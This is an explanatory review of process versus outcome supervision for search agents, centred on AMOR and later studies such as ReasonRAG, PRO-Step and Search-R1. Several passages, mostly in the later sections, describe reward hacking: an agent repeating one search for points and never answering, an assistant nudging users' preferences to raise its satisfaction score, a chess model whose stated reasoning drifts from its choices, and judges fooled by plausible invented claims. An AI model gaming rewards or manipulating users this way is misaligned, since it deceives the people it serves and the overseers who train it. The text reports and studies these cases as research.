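The strangest of these rules reverses Judge's labels when a run fails. Suppose AMOR is working on the question about the two magazines. Judge correctly labels the snippet on *Arthur's Magazine* relevant and the one on the history of women's magazines irrelevant, but the agent never finds the article on *First for Women*. The run fails, so the program reverses both labels. The model then trains on the false labels with a reward of 1, as if they were a reviewer's corrections. Leaving failed runs out of the training data, a common way to use outcome feedback, would have avoided this.

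Such reversals were probably very common. The warmed-up model's average recall on the HotpotQA test questions was 41.1 percent, so at most about 41 percent of its runs found all the gold passages. If the training questions were similar, at least about 59 percent of training runs failed. Judge was right about 95 percent of the time before adaptation, so most of the labels it then trained on would have been false.

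Judge was much more accurate than one would expect from this. The expert found 96.0 percent of its verdicts correct after outcome feedback, and recall barely moved. In the February version, where the model trained directly on the reversed labels, Judge's accuracy fell only from 96.8 to 95.3 percent. Guan and colleagues don't discuss this result. Perhaps the training didn't follow the rule as they describe it, in which case the comparison is fairer than it looks. Or perhaps the false labels for some reason did little harm to Judge but harmed other modules, which share most of the network with it.

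Even without the reversals, the two versions would differ in more than whether the feedback covers steps or whole runs. The program that computes process feedback uses the gold passages to judge which documents matter, and it gives the model a verdict on each one. Outcome feedback indicates only whether the agent found everything. Some of this difference is inherent, because many verdicts carry more information than one. But the process labels also come from an answer key prepared in advance, which an agent in use wouldn't have.

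AMOR's experiments don't test feedback on whether the answer is correct, so it is hard to say how it would have compared. Such feedback would reward lucky guesses, especially on yes/no questions. The gold-passage test avoids this and is more closely tied to whether the searches worked. But answer correctness is the kind of outcome feedback that an organization could most easily collect, because a person can often tell that an answer is wrong without knowing which passages the agent should have found.

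### How many examples each kind needs

Guan and colleagues also varied the number of HotpotQA training questions from 200 to 2,000 in steps of 200. Process feedback needed far fewer questions than outcome feedback to reach the same score. With fewer than 800 questions, outcome feedback made the agent markedly worse, while process feedback still worked well.

False labels may be part of the reason, since a few hundred mostly failed runs give the model little correct material to learn from. This explanation only partly fits the other datasets, QASPER and PubMedQA. Both have fewer than 800 training questions, but outcome feedback lowered exact match on QASPER and raised accuracy on PubMedQA by 4.1 points. This may be because runs succeed more often on PubMedQA, where the warmed-up model found about 69 percent of the gold evidence, compared with 27.5 percent on QASPER.

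Comparing the two methods by number of questions also understates the work that process feedback takes. A reviewer has to judge every output of the language model, so 200 HotpotQA questions take more than 2,000 judgments, as many as outcome feedback takes on the full training set. This doesn't matter when a program computes the labels. But an organization that pays its reviewers needs a comparison at equal amounts of work, which the learning curve doesn't show directly.

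### How good are the silver labels?

In the 50-question check, the silver labels matched the expert's judgments on 81.3 percent of outputs for Decompose, 95.2 percent for Judge, 84.4 percent for Answer and 82.0 percent for Complete. Guan and colleagues take this as support for using silver feedback, but nearly one label in five was wrong for Decompose and Complete. For Judge, the silver labels were about as accurate as the warmed-up module's verdicts, so they could do little to improve it. The check covered the adapted agent's outputs. The training data came from the warmed-up agent, so its labels may have been more or less accurate.

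The run on Skin Yard and Ostava reached a correct "no" through useless sub-queries and wrong sub-answers, an example of how a label can be wrong. The sub-answer "Soundgarden" came from a passage that mentions Skin Yard's original drummer also played in that band, and "Ladytron" came from one about a concert in Bulgaria where Ostava supported that group.

If the evidence was right, as Guan and colleagues say, outcome feedback would mark every step "right". So would their silver process rules:

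- **The sub-queries** pass because searching with them found the articles on Skin Yard and Ostava, which contain the gold evidence.
- **The sub-answers** pass because Answer cited gold passages.
- **The [FINISH] label and the final answer** pass because the agent had collected all the gold passages.

The record of the run casts some doubt on the claim that the evidence was right. Other passages the agent retrieved describe Skin Yard as an American band from Seattle and Ostava as a band from Bulgaria. The question is about where the bands come from, so the annotators probably marked those passages. If they did, Answer cited the wrong ones, and the sub-answers would fail the silver rules because of their citations, not their content. The run would also fail under outcome feedback. But the useless sub-queries would still pass the silver rules, since the searches found the right articles.

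A human reviewer should reject the sub-queries and sub-answers in either case. They can also correct the opposite mistake by accepting a good answer that is based on a passage the annotators didn't mark.

### One expert's feedback on 2,000 questions

Guan and colleagues tested human feedback by having one expert in language processing judge the warmed-up agent's steps on 2,000 HotpotQA questions. They paid $7.25 an hour for annotation. At half a minute each, 20,000 judgments would take about 170 hours and cost roughly $1,200.

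| Feedback on each step (Llama-2-7B) | HotpotQA EM | HotpotQA F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | 45.8 | 54.9 |
| Human | 50.8 | 59.2 |

The 5.0-point gain is as large as the lead of silver process feedback over outcome feedback, and equally uncertain. It suggests that the silver labels limited the agent's performance and that the main experiments underestimate the benefit of process feedback. With human feedback, the 7B model scored slightly higher than the 48.6 that the 13B model reached with silver feedback.

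However, this test compares human labels with silver ones, not process feedback with outcome feedback. Guan and colleagues did not train a version on human judgments of final answers. Those judgments would also have been better than the silver outcome labels, because a person can recognize a correct answer regardless of which passages it is based on.

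## Does later research bear out AMOR's case for process supervision?

Later research partly supports AMOR's case for process supervision. Newer search agents also gained from feedback on steps, especially when they had few training questions. But agents trained only on final answers nearly caught up when they had more data, and did so without hand-designed states.

### Two results from mathematics

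Before AMOR, two studies had compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. One version imitated people's step-by-step solutions, which counts as process supervision because it covers every step. The other learned from its own solutions, but only those that reached the right answer.

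The two versions got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 22.3 percent with process supervision and 23.5 percent with outcome supervision. But among solutions with a correct final answer, 11.4 percent contained a wrong step with process supervision, compared with 19.8 percent with outcome supervision. These two figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed. In one solution with a correct answer but a wrong step, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It found that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and correctly answered 12.

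Process feedback gave AMOR better sub-queries and passages, which matches Uesato and colleagues' finding about steps. But its 5-point lead in final answers on HotpotQA differs from their finding about answers. AMOR's unusual outcome baseline may explain some of that lead. Uesato and colleagues also expected the two kinds of feedback to differ more outside mathematics. A wrong step in a mathematics problem usually spoils the answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly trains right steps.

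In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained *reward models*, which score another model's output. Human labelers marked 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems, and a reward model learned to predict the probability that each step was correct. Its score for a solution is the product of these probabilities, so three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.16. A separate model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the reward model chose the one with the highest score. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2 percent of 500 problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-level reward model chose a correct solution 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers.

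Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large step-level model as the labeler. Process supervision again did better. AMOR also finds an advantage for step labels, but it uses them to train the agent itself. Lightman and colleagues used theirs to choose among finished solutions and left the model that wrote them unchanged. OpenAI noted in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that it was unknown how far the result would hold outside mathematics.

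### Search agents since 2025

*Search-R1*, from 2025, is the usual example of a search agent trained on outcomes. As in ReAct, its model alternates between reasoning and searching until it writes an answer. The reward is 1 if that answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

Search-R1 learns by reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps making new attempts as it changes. With the algorithm GRPO, it attempts each question several times, and attempt i gets the score

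Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. Every step in an attempt gets the same score. If all attempts at a question fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. PPO, an older algorithm, uses a second network to estimate how good an attempt is.

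Three works tested step feedback against this kind of training, all on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

- **ReasonRAG**, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, scores a step by completing the run from there several times. The score is the average of vᵢαⁿⁱ, where vᵢ is the F1 score of the i-th final answer, nᵢ is the number of steps, and α is a factor of at most 1 that penalizes long runs. The agent then learns from pairs of better and worse steps through DPO.
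- **A retrieval reward** is the subject of one experiment by Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They added it to the outcome reward of a Search-R1 agent.
- **PRO-Step**, by Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, has a model judge whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved documents support it. It combines these verdicts with final-answer scores to form pairs for DPO.

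The table shows average exact-match scores in percent. Each row is a separate comparison:

| Comparison | With step feedback | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonRAG, both versions on 5,000 questions | 34.5 | 21.3 |
| ReasonRAG, outcome version on 10,000 questions | 34.5 | 32.0 |
| Retrieval reward, 7B model, PPO | 41.9 | 43.4 |
| Retrieval reward, 7B model, GRPO | 41.0 | 42.0 |
| Retrieval reward, 3B model, PPO | 34.0 | 38.9 |
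| Retrieval reward, 3B model, GRPO | 38.5 | 38.2 |
| PRO-Step against Search-R1 | 34.5 | 32.0 |
| ReasonRAG against Search-R1, in PRO-Step's tests | 32.6 | 32.0 |

Scores from different papers are not comparable. The retrieval-reward rows average seven datasets, and the others average five. The gap between the same two agents also varies by paper. ReasonRAG led Search-R1 by 1.6 points in the ReasonRAG paper but by only 0.6 in PRO-Step's tests. AMOR's higher score on HotpotQA (45.8, against 38.7 for PRO-Step) doesn't show that it is the better agent, because AMOR adapted to HotpotQA alone, used a different search tool, and answered a sample of 500 questions.

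ReasonRAG's 13-point lead over the version trained on outcomes, with equal numbers of questions, looks like the strongest support for AMOR. However, the outcome version scored slightly below the untrained model's 22.0, so 5,000 questions were too few for it to learn anything useful. Doubling them closed most of the gap. ReasonRAG also trained on steps written by GPT-4o, while the outcome version learned from its own attempts. Copying GPT-4o can't fully explain the lead, though, because ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred steps reached only 23.9.

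The retrieval reward is a weak form of process feedback. An attempt earned an extra 0.1 only if its final answer was wrong, its format was correct, and the reference answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved passages. The bonus went to the whole attempt, so it didn't indicate which search had helped. It also ignored intermediate facts. For the question about when Radiohead's singer was born, a search that only identified Thom Yorke would earn no bonus. So the failure of this reward is little evidence about labels like AMOR's. But Jin and colleagues conclude that the outcome reward alone was enough to teach their agents to write good queries, which AMOR's outcome feedback hardly did.

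PRO-Step's 2.5-point lead over Search-R1 is better evidence for judging steps on their merits, though part of the lead may reflect different training data. Nearly three quarters of it comes from one dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, which supplied 1,000 of PRO-Step's 5,000 training questions, whereas Search-R1 is usually trained on NaturalQuestions and HotpotQA. A test within PRO-Step avoids this problem. When Kim and colleagues removed the judge and scored steps only by final answers, the average fell from 34.5 to 32.7.

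### Why the results differ

The amount of data probably explains a good deal. AMOR adapted to HotpotQA using 2,000 questions or fewer, ReasonRAG used about 5,000 questions, and Search-R1 used roughly 170,000. Step labels help most when questions are scarce, because they let the model learn from several steps in each run.

Rewards based only on the final answer can also give more frequent feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters using three such rewards. The exact-match reward did worst in all three repetitions. Rewards that gave partial credit for word overlap did better, even when the model was scored on exact match. Some of the apparent advantage of process feedback may therefore come from comparing it with an especially sparse outcome reward.

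How much process supervision helps also depends on whether the agent learns from logged runs or new ones. AMOR learned from one fixed set of runs, so under outcome feedback a good search in a failed run kept its "wrong" label. An agent that keeps generating new runs will probably repeat the search in some that succeed, so the unfair penalties partly average out.

Step signals can still help with fresh attempts if they only divide up the credit for the outcome. In *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026) multiply an attempt's GRPO score by a different positive weight at each step. The weights average 1 and are set by giving the model hints from successful attempts and measuring how much more probable each of its actions becomes. On search questions, this raised a 7B model's average from 48.6 to 49.8. Training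 the model directly to match how it behaves when given hints produced an average of only 6.2.

Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, offer an explanation for such collapses. When they gave a search agent evidence in advance, it needed 3.5 turns per question instead of 17.7. An agent that learns to imitate these shorter attempts stops searching too early. They therefore used the evidence only to adjust how strongly each step of a failed attempt counts in training. Their agent matched or beat one trained with ordinary GRPO for twice as many training steps.

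The step labels also come from different sources. AMOR's silver labels come from gold evidence and PRO-Step's partly from a judge, but ReasonRAG's come entirely from final answers. ReasonRAG therefore shows the benefit of working out which steps led to success, but not of checking whether a step is sound. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a model can still reach the right answer from an incorrect step.

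They also found that outcome labels can teach a model to judge steps. They trained a judge only on whether its verdict on a whole solution was right, yet it became good at finding the first wrong step in mathematics problems. On HotpotQA runs, the same training raised its accuracy only from 60.4 to 61.2 percent. Their analysis predicts weaker results where correct steps and correct outcomes are less closely linked.

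PRO-Step's results also raise doubts about KTO, AMOR's training method. KTO averaged 28.0, below DPO at 34.5 and supervised fine-tuning at 30.2, although KTO had beaten supervised fine-tuning in AMOR. The average exaggerates this reversal, because almost all of it comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. But KTO was also 4.4 points worse on HotpotQA. PRO-Step's supervised version may have had better examples, since it learned from steps that had beaten an alternative rather than from every step marked "right". AMOR also combined KTO with ordinary supervised training.

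### When step rewards preserve the best outcome

Rewarding an agent for its intermediate steps can lead it away from the result people want. Suppose an agent may take ten actions and earns one point whenever a search returns a gold passage. It earns the most points by repeating one successful search ten times and never answering.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition for avoiding this. Let h be everything that has happened in a run so far. Let A_out(h) be the set of next actions from which the agent can still reach the best expected outcome, and A_proc(h) the set from which it can still collect the most step reward. An agent that maximizes step rewards is then certain to behave in the best way for the outcome if and only if

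A_proc(h) ⊆ A_out(h) for every h

In the example, A_proc contains only another search, even when the agent has all the evidence and should answer.

*Potential-based shaping* is one method that meets the condition. It keeps the outcome reward and adds, after each action, the change in a measure of progress Φ, such as the number of different gold passages found. Over a run, these additions sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ is set to zero at the end of every run, the sum is the same for all runs from the same start, so it can't change which run is best. The agent still gets credit as soon as it finds a gold passage, but no more for finding it again.

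AMOR's silver labels don't guarantee the condition, because training on them can make Answer reject a useful passage that the annotators didn't mark. However, the condition applies to an agent that maximizes its rewards perfectly. For a small model with 2,000 training questions, imperfect step labels can still help overall.

### The argument from alignment

Ought, an AI research organization, also argues for process supervision on grounds other than accuracy. Its essay *The spectrum* (2022) describes a system much like AMOR, in which separately trained networks turn a question into search queries, the results into relevant extracts, and long answers into short ones. Each network learns from human demonstrations or feedback. Ought prefers such systems because they can work on tasks whose outcomes come too late to train on, such as forecasts over decades, and because there is no outcome measure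 for an AI system to game.

Uesato and colleagues explain the second reason with the example of an assistant that learns from its users' overall satisfaction. It could raise its score by nudging users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, an action earns no extra reward for later changes it causes in their preferences. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, the idea is now also called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval").

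A chess study offers some evidence that outcome training can make a model's stated reasoning a less reliable guide to its answers. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to analyze several moves and then choose one. Outcome-only training raised one 8B model's accuracy from 21 to 53 percent, but the share of positions in which it chose the move it had rated highest fell from 96 to 72 percent. When the researchers also rewarded claims that agreed with a chess engine, the model was just as accurate and chose its highest-rated move in 98 percent of positions.

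Guan and colleagues suggest that AMOR's structure would help people supervise models more capable than themselves. But reviewers still have to recognize a good step. If they can't tell sound steps from ones that only look sound, they will reward both, and training will favor whichever kind the model produces more easily.

Automated judges already have this problem. Kim, Lee and Kim used two existing step judges, one for mathematics and one for general reasoning, to pick the best of up to 128 search runs. The judges' choices got worse as the number of runs increased, and were often worse than a simple majority vote. Kim, Lee and Kim attribute this to the judges giving high scores to plausible but invented claims, because they checked whether the reasoning was coherent but not whether the documents supported it. A larger pool is more likely to contain a run that the judge overrates. *Program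 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects more generally that learned step judges bring back the "gameability and opacity" that automatic checks of final answers had removed.

Breaking the work into small steps helps only if each step is easier to check than the whole. That is plausible for judging whether a snippet is relevant to a question about a magazine, but less so for a specialized medical question. AMOR's experiments don't test this claim, because their human reviewer was an expert judging a 7B model on questions about Wikipedia, and the model was unlikely to be more capable than the reviewer.

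### What became of hand-designed control flow

Ought conceded that training a whole system end to end can almost always improve any one measure, and that the system's components then soon lose their separate meanings. Search agents have largely been trained this way. Jayadas and colleagues write that training on the final answer "removes the handwritten control flow". A simple loop remains, which runs a search when the model writes a query, inserts the results, and stops at an answer or a fixed limit. The model learns when to search again and when it has enough evidence, decisions that AMOR's designers had partly settled in advance.

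ReasonRAG uses a state machine with three states. In Reasoning, the model writes either a query or an answer. A query leads to Grounding, where the model extracts evidence from the retrieved documents before returning to Reasoning. An answer leads to Terminal, which ends the run. Markers in the model's output select the next state, much like AMOR's branch tokens. But ReasonRAG has no separate relevance check and no rule for moving to the next document. One model handles every state, and it sees its own earlier outputs instead of only the variables needed for the current step.

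PRO-Step has no such states, and the agent of Wu, Kuang and colleagues follows the free-form ReAct pattern. Both still use step signals, so process supervision evidently doesn't require a state machine. Without one, though, each step is harder to judge. A step in PRO-Step can mix reasoning with a search query, and a 32-billion-parameter model has to write an explanation before labeling the step right or wrong. A check of 500 labels against another model's found a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.
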